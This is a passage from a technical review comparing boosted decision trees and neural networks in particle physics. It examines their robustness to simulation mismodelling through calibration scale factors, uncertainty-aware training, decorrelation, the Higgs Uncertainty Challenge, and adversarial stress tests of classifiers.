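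Light jets, which come from lighter quarks and gluons, require a different method. Their tracks mostly seem displaced only because of measurement errors, unlike the displaced tracks in bottom jets. These errors are about as likely to put a track behind the collision point as in front of it, so the collaboration runs a version of the classifier that uses only tracks displaced backwards. It then multiplies the fraction of jets that pass by a correction factor from simulation to get the background efficiency. If 1.5% of jets pass and the factor is 0.6, the background efficiency is 0.9%. The factor is typically between 0.3 and 1, so this measurement also depends partly on the simulation.

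### What a scale factor corrects

Suppose the simulation gives a signal efficiency of 70%, but physicists measure 66.5% in recorded data. If 1,000 signal events occur, the uncorrected simulation predicts that 700 will pass the cut, but only 665 do. An analyst who trusted the simulation would conclude that the signal was 5% weaker than it is. Weighting each passing simulated signal event by the scale factor, 66.5/70 = 0.95, corrects the prediction to 665.

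The scale factor does not change any recorded event's score, so it does not help the classifier separate signal from background. Suppose there are also 100,000 background events, of which 1% pass the selection in simulation and 1.2% pass in recorded data.

| | Signal that passes | Background that passes | Signal divided by √background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 700 | 1,000 | 22.1 |
| Recorded data | 665 | 1,200 | 19.2 |
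| Simulation with scale factors of 0.95 and 1.2 | 665 | 1,200 | 19.2 |

The last column roughly measures how clearly the signal stands out. Once the scale factors correct the prediction, the expected sensitivity is lower than the simulation suggested. Only a better classifier could recover any of the lost separation.

Each scale factor applies to one classifier at one cut. The ATLAS Collaboration calls measuring these factors a significant bottleneck, because physicists must repeat the work for every new algorithm. By 2024 they had measured them for only a few of the networks that use a jet's individual particles. A slightly weaker classifier with well-measured efficiencies may therefore be more useful than a stronger one without them, whether it is a tree or a network.

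### When an uncertain input is worth using

An input that separates the classes well may also be one that the simulation describes badly. Nachman derives a condition for when to use it. Suppose an existing selection keeps a fraction ε₂ of B background events, and physicists consider adding a cut on another, independent input. The new cut keeps a fraction ε_S of the signal and a fraction ε_B of the background, and r is the relative uncertainty on ε_B. The cut improves the analysis if

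(ε_S / √ε_B) × (1 − ½ ε_B ε₂ r² B) > 1

Without uncertainty, only the first bracket would matter. The term subtracted in the second bracket is the penalty for uncertainty. It grows with B because random fluctuations in the background grow only as √B, while the error from a wrong efficiency grows in proportion to B.

If ε_B, ε₂ and r are all 10%, the penalty is ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1² × B, which is 0.05 for 1,000 background events and 0.5 for 10,000. The formula is an approximation for small penalties, and the full expression replaces the second bracket with 1/√(1 + 2 × penalty), which is less severe for large samples.

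| Background events | Penalty term | Sensitivity left, full expression | Signal efficiency the new cut needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 71% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 30% | More than 100% |

Without any uncertainty in the background efficiency, the cut would need to keep 32% of the signal. With 1,000 background events, the uncertainty hardly matters. With 100,000, the cut makes the analysis worse even if it keeps every signal event. If physicists could measure the background efficiency to 3% instead of 10%, the cut would need to keep only 44% of the signal at 100,000 events. A control sample can therefore help a large analysis more than a more robust classifier can. MiniBooNE faced a similar trade-off with its 172-input BDT, which separated events better but had larger systematic errors.

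### Networks that take the nuisance parameter as an input

To reduce the loss from a training mismatch, Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson (2021), in *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics*, like Neal, propose giving the classifier the nuisance parameter as an extra input, so that it learns the best score for each value. They call this an uncertainty-aware classifier. Nobody knows the true value of the parameter in recorded data, so the analysis tries many:

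1. Choose a trial value and calculate the score of every recorded event with that value as input.
2. Make a histogram of the scores, and the same histogram for signal and background events simulated with that value.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded histogram is for each possible signal strength, and reduce the probability if the trial value disagrees with what physicists already know about the parameter.
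4. Repeat for other trial values. For each signal strength, keep the value that makes the recorded data most probable.

Ghosh and colleagues first tested an uncertainty-aware classifier on a toy problem with two inputs and an angle z as the nuisance parameter. Signal events have average inputs of (cos z, sin z), background events have the negatives of those averages, and each input has a standard deviation of 0.7. An ordinary classifier trained at 45 degrees gives both inputs equal weight. At 90 degrees only one input separates the classes, and the ordinary classifier's AUC falls from 0.978 to 0.924. The uncertainty-aware classifier, given the correct value of z, stays at 0.978.

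The ordinary classifier still gave the correct signal strength at 90 degrees, but with a larger uncertainty. This fits Nachman's distinction, since the training simulation was wrong but the histograms used for prediction covered the true angle. The test was almost certain to give the correct signal strength, because Ghosh and colleagues made the histograms and the "observed" data from the same events.

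They also tested the method on simulated Higgs decays with an uncertain tau energy scale. It matched networks trained at the true scale, whether the energies were 20% too low, correct or 10% too high. The ordinary network matched them only when the energies were correct. Training on a mixture of energy scales without giving the network the scale as an input gave slightly worse results even at the correct scale, because the network learned an average of the best answers for each scale.

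A BDT could use a nuisance parameter in the same way, since the algorithm that grows the trees would treat it like any other input. Physicists can also build the uncertainties into the quantity that training minimises. The CMS Collaboration (2025) did this for Higgs decays to tau particles in *Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses*. Compared with ordinary training, this method reduced the uncertainty on the signal strength by 12% for one way of producing the Higgs boson and by 16% for another.

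### Training that removes the dependence

Another approach, which physicists call decorrelation, is to train the classifier so that its score does not depend on the nuisance parameter. A common method trains a second network to predict the parameter from the classifier's score, and penalises the classifier when the predictions are accurate. This is also called adversarial training, but it does not use the worst-case input changes that Stein and colleagues used.

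Decorrelation is useful when physicists estimate the background from recorded data. Suppose they select signal with two cuts, one on the score and one on another quantity. If 400 background events pass only the score cut, 50 pass only the other cut and 2,000 pass neither, they expect 400 × 50/2,000 = 10 background events to pass both. This calculation assumes that the two quantities are independent for background events, which decorrelation can help ensure.

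Using decorrelation to counter mismodelling can reduce a classifier's performance. In the toy problem with the angle, a classifier whose score did not depend on the angle at all would be unable to separate the classes. *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020) describes an early comparison in which decorrelation had only a minor advantage over training on a mixture of parameter values.

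More seriously, decorrelation can hide an error without removing it. In *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, Ghosh and Nachman (2021) trained a network on Pythia to recognise jets from W bosons. Physicists often take the difference between Pythia and Herwig as the uncertainty from hadronisation. At a signal efficiency of 10%, the network's background rejection differed by about 40% between the two programs. They then trained another network so that its score could not be used to tell which program had made a jet, and the difference fell to about 20%. But the difference between Pythia and a third program, Sherpa, hardly changed. A physicist with only Pythia and Herwig would have reported half the uncertainty, although the network was no more reliable on jets unlike those from either program.

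The same problem appeared with an approximation in the theory of top-quark production. Decorrelation at least halved the score's sensitivity to the usual test of the approximation, but the gap to a more accurate calculation stayed the same or grew. Decorrelation also cut overall performance by about half.

### The Higgs uncertainty challenge

The simulated Higgs events published by Benato and colleagues come from a 2024 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that tested how well methods handle known nuisance parameters. Each entry received sets of unlabelled events with an unknown signal strength between 0.1 and 3 and unknown values of six nuisance parameters. Three changed the measured energies and momenta, and three changed the amounts of background. For each set, the entry had to give an interval that would contain the true signal strength 68.27% of the time.

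Benato and colleagues scored the entries with the formula −ln((w + 0.01) × f), where w is the average width of the intervals. The factor f is 1 when the coverage, the fraction of intervals that contain the true value, is close to 68.27%, and grows quickly as the coverage moves away. The penalty is larger when coverage is too low than when it is too high. Narrow intervals therefore earned a high score only if their coverage was also close to 68.27%. The organisers tested the finalists on 1,000 trials of 100 sets each, with a different true signal strength in each trial. The results are on FAIR Universe's *Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* page.

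| Entry | Main model type | Average coverage | Average width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEPHY (joint first) | Neural networks | 66.8% | 0.460 | −0.582 |
| Ibrahime (joint first) | Neural networks | 67.0% | 0.497 | −0.576 |
| Hzume (third) | Decision trees | 66.6% | 0.813 | −2.165 |

HEPHY, a team from Vienna, trained one group of networks to tell the four types of event apart and another to predict how the probability of each event changes with the energy scales. It then fitted the signal strength and all six nuisance parameters together. Because it used the networks' output directly as a likelihood ratio, training errors could cause bias, so it carefully calibrated the output on simulated events. Its intervals were 20% narrower than those from a traditional histogram analysis.

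*Contrastive Normalizing Flows for Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Estimation* (2025) describes the method of the other joint winner, Ibrahim Elsharkawy. Networks learn the probability density of one class while assigning low density to events of the other, and their outputs become extra inputs to a classifier trained on events with many shifts. These outputs changed little when the energy scales moved. The two winning methods made different errors, and *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining the methods.

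The third entry, by Yota Hashizume, used decision trees to score events and estimate the nuisance parameters, then predicted the interval from summary statistics of each set. Its intervals were about 77% wider than HEPHY's. The challenge did not isolate the effect of model type, because the entries also differed in their statistical methods and computing time. Hashizume's models took one hour to train on a single processor core, compared with 200 core hours for HEPHY's.

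All three scores are lower than their interval widths alone would give. With the right coverage in every trial, HEPHY's average width would give a score of about 0.76 instead of −0.58. So although its average coverage was nearly right, far too many or too few of its intervals must have contained the true value in some trials.

The challenge also covers only shifts that physicists can describe. Contestants had the program that produces these shifts, so they could train on as many shifted events as they wanted. Benato and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected errors are not covered.

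### Correlations that nobody has checked

The main objection to Nachman's view is that physicists can check only a few quantities in recorded data, while a modern classifier may use thousands of relationships between its inputs. The ATLAS top-quark networks that use individual particles have about 200 inputs per jet on average. Those inputs form about 20,000 pairs, and the simulation might get the correlation within any pair wrong. The networks can also use relationships among three or more inputs. Small shifts in many inputs can also pass the usual checks. Nachman accepts much of this, calling uncertainties in many dimensions the "single biggest challenge" for such networks.

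Physicists may not need to check every correlation, because only the score enters the analysis. If they measure how often real bottom jets pass the cut, the measurement includes the effect of every correlation in those jets, known or not. But the result may be wrong for other jets. Suppose the control sample contains two kinds of bottom jet in equal numbers, with true scale factors of 1.00 and 0.90, so physicists measure 0.95. If 90% of the jets in a search are of the second kind, the correct factor is 0.91, and the corrected prediction is still about 4% too high. The usual scale factors depend on a jet's type and momentum, and sometimes its direction, so they would miss any other differences between jets. A classifier that uses more detail has more ways to treat such jets differently. A hypothetical particle may have no control sample.

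Calibrations also tend to cover only part of the classifier's output. Kim and Yang (2026), in *Data-Driven, Geometry-Aware Optimal-Transport Calibration of Flavor Taggers*, note that they often apply only at a few fixed cuts or to a single score, although modern classifiers give each jet several probabilities. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps*, corrected the probabilities for bottom, charm and light jets together, at every value. It used a transport map, which shifts the simulated probabilities as little as possible to match their distribution in recorded data. After the correction, simulation and data agreed for the jet quantities that ATLAS analyses use.

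This calibration captures correlations among the three outputs, but ATLAS derived it only for bottom jets, from events with top-quark pairs. It cannot show whether two jets with the same probabilities come from regions of the input space that the simulation describes equally well. Calibration can also leave a bias, as it did for the large network in the quark-fraction study.

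## Whether the structure of decision trees protects them

A more stable classifier leaves physicists less to correct, however well they calibrate it. The MiniBooNE tests suggest that boosted trees are more stable than neural networks, but they do not show why. Trees have several properties that might explain the difference. A property can do so only if it reduces the harm when recorded events differ from the training events and ordinary networks lack it.

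### Order-preserving changes

Roe and colleagues point out that boosting gives exactly the same results after replacing an input with any function of it that keeps the events in the same order. The choice of dividing line depends only on that order. Suppose the best line for momentum is at 50 GeV. If a physicist trains on the logarithm of the momentum instead, the algorithm puts the line at ln 50 = 3.91, and the same events fall on each side. A new event with momentum 49 GeV has a logarithm of 3.89 and still falls below the line.

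This works because the line moves with the events, whereas mismodelling changes only the recorded events and leaves the line where training put it. If the real detector reads every momentum 10% too high, the order of the events is unchanged, but an event with a true momentum of 46 GeV now reads 50.6 and lands on the wrong side of the line at 50 GeV, as does every other event between 45.5 and 50. The MiniBooNE tests that raised or lowered all inputs together made order-preserving changes of this kind, and the trees had no special protection against them.

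Replacing each input value with one based on its rank before training makes a network, like a tree, almost insensitive to order-preserving changes applied to all the events. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) did this in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, which compared trees and networks on 45 tabular datasets (tables with a different quantity in each column). They chose the new values so that each input followed a Gaussian distribution.

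A physicist could rank the recorded events among themselves, which would cancel out a uniform miscalibration for both trees and networks. But the ranks also depend on the proportions of signal and background, which may differ between simulation and recorded data.

### Jumps at thresholds

A tree's score is constant between thresholds, so a small shift in the inputs leaves most events' scores unchanged. An example shows that this mostly redistributes the harm rather than reducing it.

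Suppose the events are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and every recorded value is 0.1 too high. The first classifier is a single tree that outputs −1 below a threshold of 0 and 1 above it. The second averages a hundred such trees, with thresholds spaced evenly from −0.99 to 0.99. The third is a network that has learned f(x) = x.

With the single tree, only events between −0.1 and 0 cross the threshold. They are 5% of the events, and each one's score changes by 2. With a hundred trees, the thresholds are 0.02 apart, so a typical event crosses five of them. Each crossing changes the trees' average by 2/100, so the five together change it by 0.1. The network's score also changes by 0.1.

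| Classifier | Events whose score changes | Typical change | Average change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 5% | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 trees | 99.5% | 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.010 |
| Network | 100% | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The hundred trees have a slightly smaller average only because events near 1 have no more thresholds to cross. For a score f that never falls as x rises, a small shift δ changes the average by about

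δ × (f(1) − f(−1)) / 2

The formula does not include the number or size of the steps. All three scores rise from −1 to 1, so each changes by about δ on average.

An analyst who keeps events with scores above 0 would see no difference between the three, because about 5% of the events newly pass in each case. How the changes are distributed matters if the analysis uses the score itself, as the quark-fraction study did. The average squared change is twenty times larger for the single tree than for the network, and a hundred trees are about as good as the network. Networks can also have flat regions. A network that learned tanh(10x) would be almost constant outside the range from −0.3 to 0.3 and steep inside, much like a single tree.

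The average change grows when a score rises and falls repeatedly. Suppose the algorithm also gives a score of 1 to events in a narrow window from −0.60 to −0.55. The shift moves these events out of the window and others into it, which doubles the average change from 0.1 to 0.2. LHCb designed its bonsai BDT to avoid narrow windows of this kind.

Trees may be more prone to this problem than networks. Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the labels of their training data, which removed irregular patterns. Slight smoothing markedly reduced the accuracy of the trees but hardly affected the networks, which suggests that the networks had not learned those patterns. Learning irregular patterns helps when the test data contain them in the same places, as they did here. After a shift, the patterns are in the wrong places, although Grinsztajn and colleagues did not test that.

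The usual algorithm also ignores how far events lie from a threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives an example with ten points. The algorithm chooses a split that classifies eight of them correctly, but small changes to the inputs could make it wrong on all ten. A split on the other input classifies only seven correctly, but still does so after any change of the same size. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), deeper trees were more accurate on the test set but less robust to changes of up to 5% in the inputs.

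### Outside the training range

The classifiers in the example differ more when an event falls outside their training range. At x = 1.5, all hundred trees vote 1, and they would do the same at x = 100. The network's output is 1.5 at x = 1.5 and keeps rising as x increases.

This matters most when other inputs push the score in the opposite direction. Suppose a second input adds −1.2 to the score and the cut is at 0. The trees give −0.2 and reject the event, while the network gives 0.3 and accepts it. The trees' limit on the influence of the value 1.5 is appropriate if that value comes from a faulty sensor, but the network's decision is correct if the event contains a particle that travelled unusually far before decaying.

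Both cases occur at the Large Hadron Collider. LHCb built its monotonic network for the second case, but Nolte and colleagues note that many outliers come from imperfections in the experiment. An ordinary network may follow neither pattern. When Nolte and colleagues trained one from ten random starting points on data with a single input, its behavior outside the training data was unpredictable.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that outside the training data, the predictions of networks that use the ReLU function quickly become straight lines in every direction from the origin. They proved this for very wide networks with two layers and saw it in experiments with many other sizes. These predictions are good only if the true relationship is also straight and the training data cover enough directions. Classifiers can also be falsely certain. In *Why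 ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that ReLU classifiers almost always give high-confidence predictions far from the training data.

But not all networks keep rising. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight image and text datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often drifted towards a constant, close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. They trace this to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals and the network's constant terms dominate. By contrast, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found that the predictions of a network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides, even though a single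 GELU unit levels off on one. Physicists therefore need to test how their own network extrapolates.

Flat predictions do the most harm when the task is to predict a number. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built tables from arithmetic problems and tested models on the rows with the largest answers, nearly all of which were larger than any answer in training. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average test answer, and negative for anything worse. The table shows the median R² over 100 problems, each with about 100 training rows.

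| Model | Type | Median R² |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | −3.35 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | −4.06 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | −5.22 |
| RealMLP | Network | −4.35 |
| TabM | Network | −1.18 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | Network trained in advance on many artificial tables | 0.76 |
| Always the largest training answer | – | −1.67 |

The trees could not predict a value above the largest answer in their training data. Most of the networks could, but they failed too and rarely extrapolated well.

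Test events can also fall into a gap inside the training range. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, removed regions from 22 tables, trained models on the rest, and tested them on the missing regions. On average, the R² of LightGBM fell by 0.25 more than the R² of a model built from smooth curves. The difference was statistically significant, but much of it came from two tables. The median difference was 0.12, and LightGBM's R² fell less on four tables. The smooth model is not an ordinary network, and Dimitriadis and colleagues searched for regions that were hard to predict.

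Extrapolation probably explains little of the gap at MiniBooNE. Among 15,000 training events, the values of a Gaussian input extend nearly four standard deviations from the mean. Even a shift of 1.3 standard deviations, the largest that a 10% change caused in any of the public inputs examined earlier, would push less than 1% of events beyond that range. Unusual combinations of inputs may be more common than out-of-range values, but the constant score a tree gives them is not necessarily right.

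### Averaging many trees

Combining models, as a BDT does with its trees, reduces the differences between one training and the next. At MiniBooNE, the BDTs did vary less between trainings than the networks at most signal efficiencies. If each of N models has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ = 0.2 and N = 50, the standard deviation of the average is 0.46σ. The formula does not depend on the models being trees, so physicists can average networks as well.

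Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between models, and models trained on the same simulation share its mistakes. Suppose a shift raises an event's score by 0.2 on average, and the exact amount varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging 50 independent trainings reduces the standard deviation to 0.014, but the score is still about 0.2 too high.

In *Back to the Roots*, Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023) averaged 50 trainings of each kind of model in a simulated search for new particles. When they added ten useless inputs, the averaged boosted decision tree (BDT) did significantly better than the best single BDT. Averaging also improved the neural network, but each training had done so poorly that the averaged network was still far worse than the averaged BDT.

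Another argument is that a change in one input rarely affects every tree in a forest. *Learning entanglement from tomography data* (2025) compares a network with a random forest on quantum measurements. The network was more accurate without noise, but the forest was sometimes more accurate when one measurement was noisy. The paper's explanation is that each tree uses the inputs differently, while a network often relies on correlations between them.

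This protection weakens quickly when many inputs change together, as they do if an energy scale is wrong. If each tree uses five of 50 inputs, picked at random, a change in one input leaves 90% of the trees unaffected, but a change in 25 inputs leaves only 2.5% unaffected.

Boosted trees also differ from forests, because boosting grows each tree to correct the ones before it. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, adding trees made a random forest slightly more robust to noise but a boosted model less robust.

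### Ignoring uninformative inputs

At each step, a tree algorithm picks the input that best separates the classes, so it seldom picks an uninformative input, one that does not help to separate them. A network starts with random weights on all its inputs and has to learn from the examples which weights to reduce.

Finke and colleagues tested this in the search where they averaged their models. They hid 772 simulated signal events among about 120,000 background events, then trained classifiers to tell this mixture from a sample of pure background. They measured the signal efficiency divided by the square root of the background efficiency, which is roughly the factor by which a cut would improve the significance of a signal. For example, a cut that keeps 30% of the signal and 0.04% of the background scores 15.

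With four physically motivated inputs, the BDT reached a score of 15. Finke and colleagues then added inputs of random Gaussian noise. With five noise inputs, the network's best score fell below 4. With 50, the BDT still did significantly better than guessing.

Freytsis, Perelstein and San (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Irrelevant Features*, found the same pattern in a similar search. The BDT and the network performed about equally without useless inputs. With 16 useless inputs, the network became essentially ineffective. The BDT still scored about 7, and retuning it recovered much of the original performance. They also found that the real inputs contributed far more to the BDT's training than the noise did.

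The effect also appears outside particle physics. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained on at most 10,000 examples per table in their main benchmark, which included the public MiniBooNE events. Adding uninformative inputs widened the performance gap between trees and ordinary networks, and removing them narrowed it. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) reports that, on larger tables, ordinary networks also overfit such inputs more than boosted trees do. *TabPFN* (2022) reports that uninformative inputs also reduced the performance of the first version of TabPFN, while LightGBM's performance stayed roughly constant.

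The explanation lies partly in how the models combine inputs. Replacing two inputs, a and b, with the mixtures 0.8a + 0.6b and −0.6a + 0.8b is an example of a rotation. An ordinary network can undo a rotation because its first layer takes weighted sums of the inputs. A tree splits on one input at a time, so after a rotation it can split only on mixtures. When Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated their data at random, the networks overtook the trees. In the search by Finke and colleagues, rotation halved the BDT's best score, and with three noise inputs added, the rotated BDT did no better than guessing. The network's score fell less. A tree's ability to ignore useless inputs therefore depends on physicists choosing inputs that are each meaningful on their own.

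Some tree algorithms ignore noise inputs better than others. Finke and colleagues compared four of them on data with ten noise inputs. A modern boosting algorithm, which sorts each input into at most 255 bins, kept much of its performance, while a random forest, AdaBoost and the BDT from a package widely used in particle physics all lost a lot. Networks also differ. In tests by Grinsztajn and colleagues, a network that first processes each input separately was less affected by such inputs than ordinary networks were.

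Physicists now use the trees' advantage to add many more inputs. In *Kitchen Sink Anomaly Detection*, Das, Hein and colleagues (2026) gave BDTs up to about 1,000 physical quantities. Across several hypothetical signals, the search was on average about 2.5 times as sensitive as with the usual four inputs. *Towards anomaly detection searches for new physics signatures including Higgs bosons* (2026) describes a search that uses BDTs partly because they can handle potentially uninformative inputs.

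None of these experiments tested distribution shift. Finke and colleagues assumed a perfect sample of background events, and the noise inputs had the same distribution in training and testing. Useless inputs can still cause harm if their distribution shifts. Suppose a network has left a weight of 0.05 on each of 20 useless inputs, and all of them are 0.5 higher in recorded data than in the simulation. The network's score rises by 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5. The score of a BDT that never used those inputs would not change.

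This protects a BDT only from inputs that are useless in the simulation. If an input separates the classes in the simulation but not in recorded data, the algorithm will pick it, because it chooses inputs using only the simulation. Such an input caused the avoidable loss in the earlier toy example.

### Which reasons hold up

Some trees handle uninformative inputs better than ordinary networks do, and this is the only structural advantage that could carry over to shifted data. Trees are unaffected by order-preserving changes to an input if the training data change in the same way, but this does not help when only the recorded events shift. Splitting on thresholds redistributes the changes in score without reducing their average. A tree's score stays constant outside the training range, which helps with faulty measurements but hurts with genuine outliers. Averaging works for networks too,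 and it does not remove errors that the averaged models share.

The surviving reason could explain part of the MiniBooNE result. Yang and colleagues chose their 30 inputs by name, so some were probably weak, and a network has difficulty learning which inputs to ignore from training samples of only 15,000 events. If this is the cause, the gap under smearing should shrink when physicists remove the weak inputs or train on more events. The published tests don't show whether it does, because they always used 30 inputs and samples of the same size. A weakness of this explanation is that MiniBooNE's trees used an older form of boosting, closer to the AdaBoost that lost much of its performance when Finke and colleagues added noise.

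## Random input changes compared with worst-case input changes

The MiniBooNE tests distorted the inputs by random amounts that did not depend on the classifiers. But a simulation's errors might push many inputs in the directions that harm a classifier most. Physicists disagree about which case better describes real simulation errors. The answer matters for comparing trees with networks, because trees did better under MiniBooNE's random smearing but worse in an early test of worst-case changes.

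### Why coordinated changes do more harm

An adversarial perturbation greatly degrades a classifier's performance because the small effects of many input changes add up. Suppose a classifier has 100 independent inputs, each a Gaussian of width 1 with mean 0.1 for signal and −0.1 for background. The best score is their sum divided by 10, which has the same distributions as the score in the earlier toy example (means of 1 and −1, width 1, cut at 1). The table shows the effect of changing every input by 0.1.

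| Change to every input | Typical change in score | Signal efficiency | Background efficiency | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.92 |
| Up or down at random | 0.1 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.92 |
| Up in all events | 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Down in signal, up in background | 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.50 |

Random changes to the inputs mostly cancel each other out, so with n equally important inputs, coordinated changes of the same size move the score √n times as far. For the 100 inputs here, that is ten times as far. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this relation between random and worst-case changes from linear classifiers like this one to nonlinear ones.

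The change in the last row can also be hard to notice. In an equal mixture of signal and background, each input's mean stays at 0 and its variance falls from 1.01 to 1.00. With 10,000 events, the variance is uncertain by 0.014, so a histogram of the input would not reveal the change, even though the classifier no longer separates the classes at all. A pure sample of 10,000 background events would reveal it, because each input's mean would be off by ten times its uncertainty.

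### A worst case that passes the usual checks

Physicists use adversarial perturbations to put an upper limit on the harm an unknown error could do. If a classifier keeps its performance under the most harmful change of a given size, they can ignore real errors of that size. If its performance drops, they know that such an error would be harmful but not whether it exists.

Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, applied this idea to networks that distinguish Z boson jets from ordinary jets. They imagined a demon that alters events on their way to the detector to confuse the network without physicists noticing. One network used the jet's momentum, direction, mass and a measure of its two-part structure. The other was a particle-flow network that used up to 64 energy deposits per jet, or about 200 low-level numbers.

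They first altered only the signal jets. In ten small steps, they shifted each input value by at most about 1% in total, in the direction that made the jet look more like background. They measured the discovery significance relative to using no classifier.

| Inputs | AUC | Best relative significance | After the 1% changes | Loss under the constrained changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level | 0.79 | about 1.5 | about 30% lower | about 15% |
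| Low-level | 0.88 | about 2.5 | about 30% lower | about 25% |

The low-level network would still reach about 1.75 after losing 30%, more than the high-level network reached before the changes. Nachman and Shimmin also plotted the effect of random changes of the same size, but gave no numbers for it.

A physicist might notice these changes, since nothing kept the distributions of mass and momentum the same. The last column of the table comes from a better disguised version:

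1. They trained a second network to take any jet and return an altered copy, with changes of about 2% at most.
2. For signal jets, training rewarded copies that the classifier scored as background.
3. For background jets, it penalised any change in the classifier's score, the jet's mass or the jet's momentum.
4. They accepted the result only if the background distributions of these three quantities hardly changed.

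The same network altered both signal and background jets, so its changes could represent one consistent error in a simulation. Nachman and Shimmin then made the usual check in a control region of low scores, where they expected less than 10% of the signal. The altered background agreed with the original within statistical fluctuations in all three quantities. But at the cut that looked best in the simulation, the low-level network's significance was about 25% lower than predicted.

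The check failed because the control region contains mostly background, but the changes affected the classifier's response to signal. If physicists expected 100 signal events to pass, only about 75 would. They could then miss a discovery or wrongly rule out a theory.

The high-level network lost less because it relies heavily on the jet's mass, which the alterations had to preserve. Its advantage therefore depends partly on physicists being able to check the mass in recorded data. Nachman and Shimmin also made the low-level network less vulnerable by stopping its training early. It was almost immune when they trained it only until it matched the high-level network's performance. This supports the complexity view, although networks trained from some random starting points were exceptions.

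Nachman and Shimmin acknowledge that the method does not give a true upper limit, because it is hard to prove that an algorithm has found the most harmful change. Their algorithms could not split particles or add low-energy ones, which simulations model least reliably.

### Limiting changes to the measurement errors

A flat limit of 1% or 2% ignores the fact that detectors measure some quantities better than others. Flek and colleagues built MiniFool, an algorithm that weighs each change against the uncertainty of the input. For each event, it minimises

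(1/N) × Σ ((change in input i) / σᵢ)² + (score)²

where N is the number of inputs, σᵢ is the uncertainty of input i, and the score is the network's confidence in its original answer, between 0 and 1. The second term can fall by at most 1, so MiniFool never makes an average squared change larger than one squared standard deviation.

Independent measurement errors can have about the same average squared size as a worst-case change, but they rarely all push the output in the harmful direction. Suppose the harm depends equally on 600 inputs. If each one changes by one standard deviation in the harmful direction, the total effect is √600, or about 24, times as large as the typical effect of independent errors. A test based only on the size of the changes would accept this as ordinary noise. Whether the change is plausible therefore depends on whether real errors are coordinated.

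Flek and colleagues used MiniFool on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. In 2024 IceCube reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, which a network had selected from images of the light signals, with an expected background of 0.5 events. With an assumed uncertainty of 10% on each signal, one candidate lost its classification. The other six kept theirs until the assumed uncertainty reached about 100%, which the experiment excludes. Simulated electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos were about as easy to flip as the one candidate. One background event among the seven would be consistent with the expected 0.5, which gives a 39% chance of at least one.

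The same pattern appeared for jets from bottom quarks. Flek and colleagues trained DeepJet, a CMS network with more than 600 inputs, on 10 million simulated jets. Among jets it classified with high confidence, the wrong classifications were easier to flip than the right ones. Its AUC over the whole test sample fell from 0.932 to 0.887 with an assumed uncertainty of 0.03% on the scaled inputs, and to 0.752 with an uncertainty of 100%. They call this a stress test because they gave every input the same uncertainty instead of a realistic one.

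### Changes hidden from histograms and correlations

MiniFool alters each event separately and may shift an input the same way in most events, which physicists would notice in a histogram. The algorithm in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing some of an event's values with random draws from the histograms of those inputs. It tries up to 100 times, stopping if the network changes its answer. The histograms stayed nearly the same, but the correlations between the redrawn inputs weakened, so checking the correlations could reveal the change.

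Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, used an algorithm called CONSERVAttack that tries to preserve the histograms and linear correlations of the whole sample. For each input of each event, it lists possible changes in the harmful direction and picks the one that disturbs them least. The fooling ratio, the fraction of events whose predicted class changes, averaged 0.89 for a network that separates Higgs events from background using 30 inputs, and 0.675 for a jet network with 87 inputs.

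These numbers overstate the danger because CONSERVAttack limits changes to the sample as a whole, not to each event, so a single event can move much further than measurement error could move it. The correlations also changed somewhat. For the jets, the correlation matrix changed by 18% overall. Each input's correlation with itself is always 1, so the other entries together changed by more than 18%. Bechtle and colleagues set no fixed threshold for what a physicist would notice and relied partly on visual inspection.

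A variant applied the limits only in a control region, chosen with a cut on a reconstructed mass, and allowed any change elsewhere. The overall fooling ratio was nearly 0.8. Checks in the control region would not have revealed these changes, which is a more useful finding than the high ratio, since large changes to events can obviously fool a network.

A check that uses more information can reveal altered events. Bechtle and colleagues trained another network to tell them from unaltered ones. After they removed the events it flagged, the fooling ratio for Higgs events fell to between 0.05 and 0.08.

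### A test with both kinds of limit

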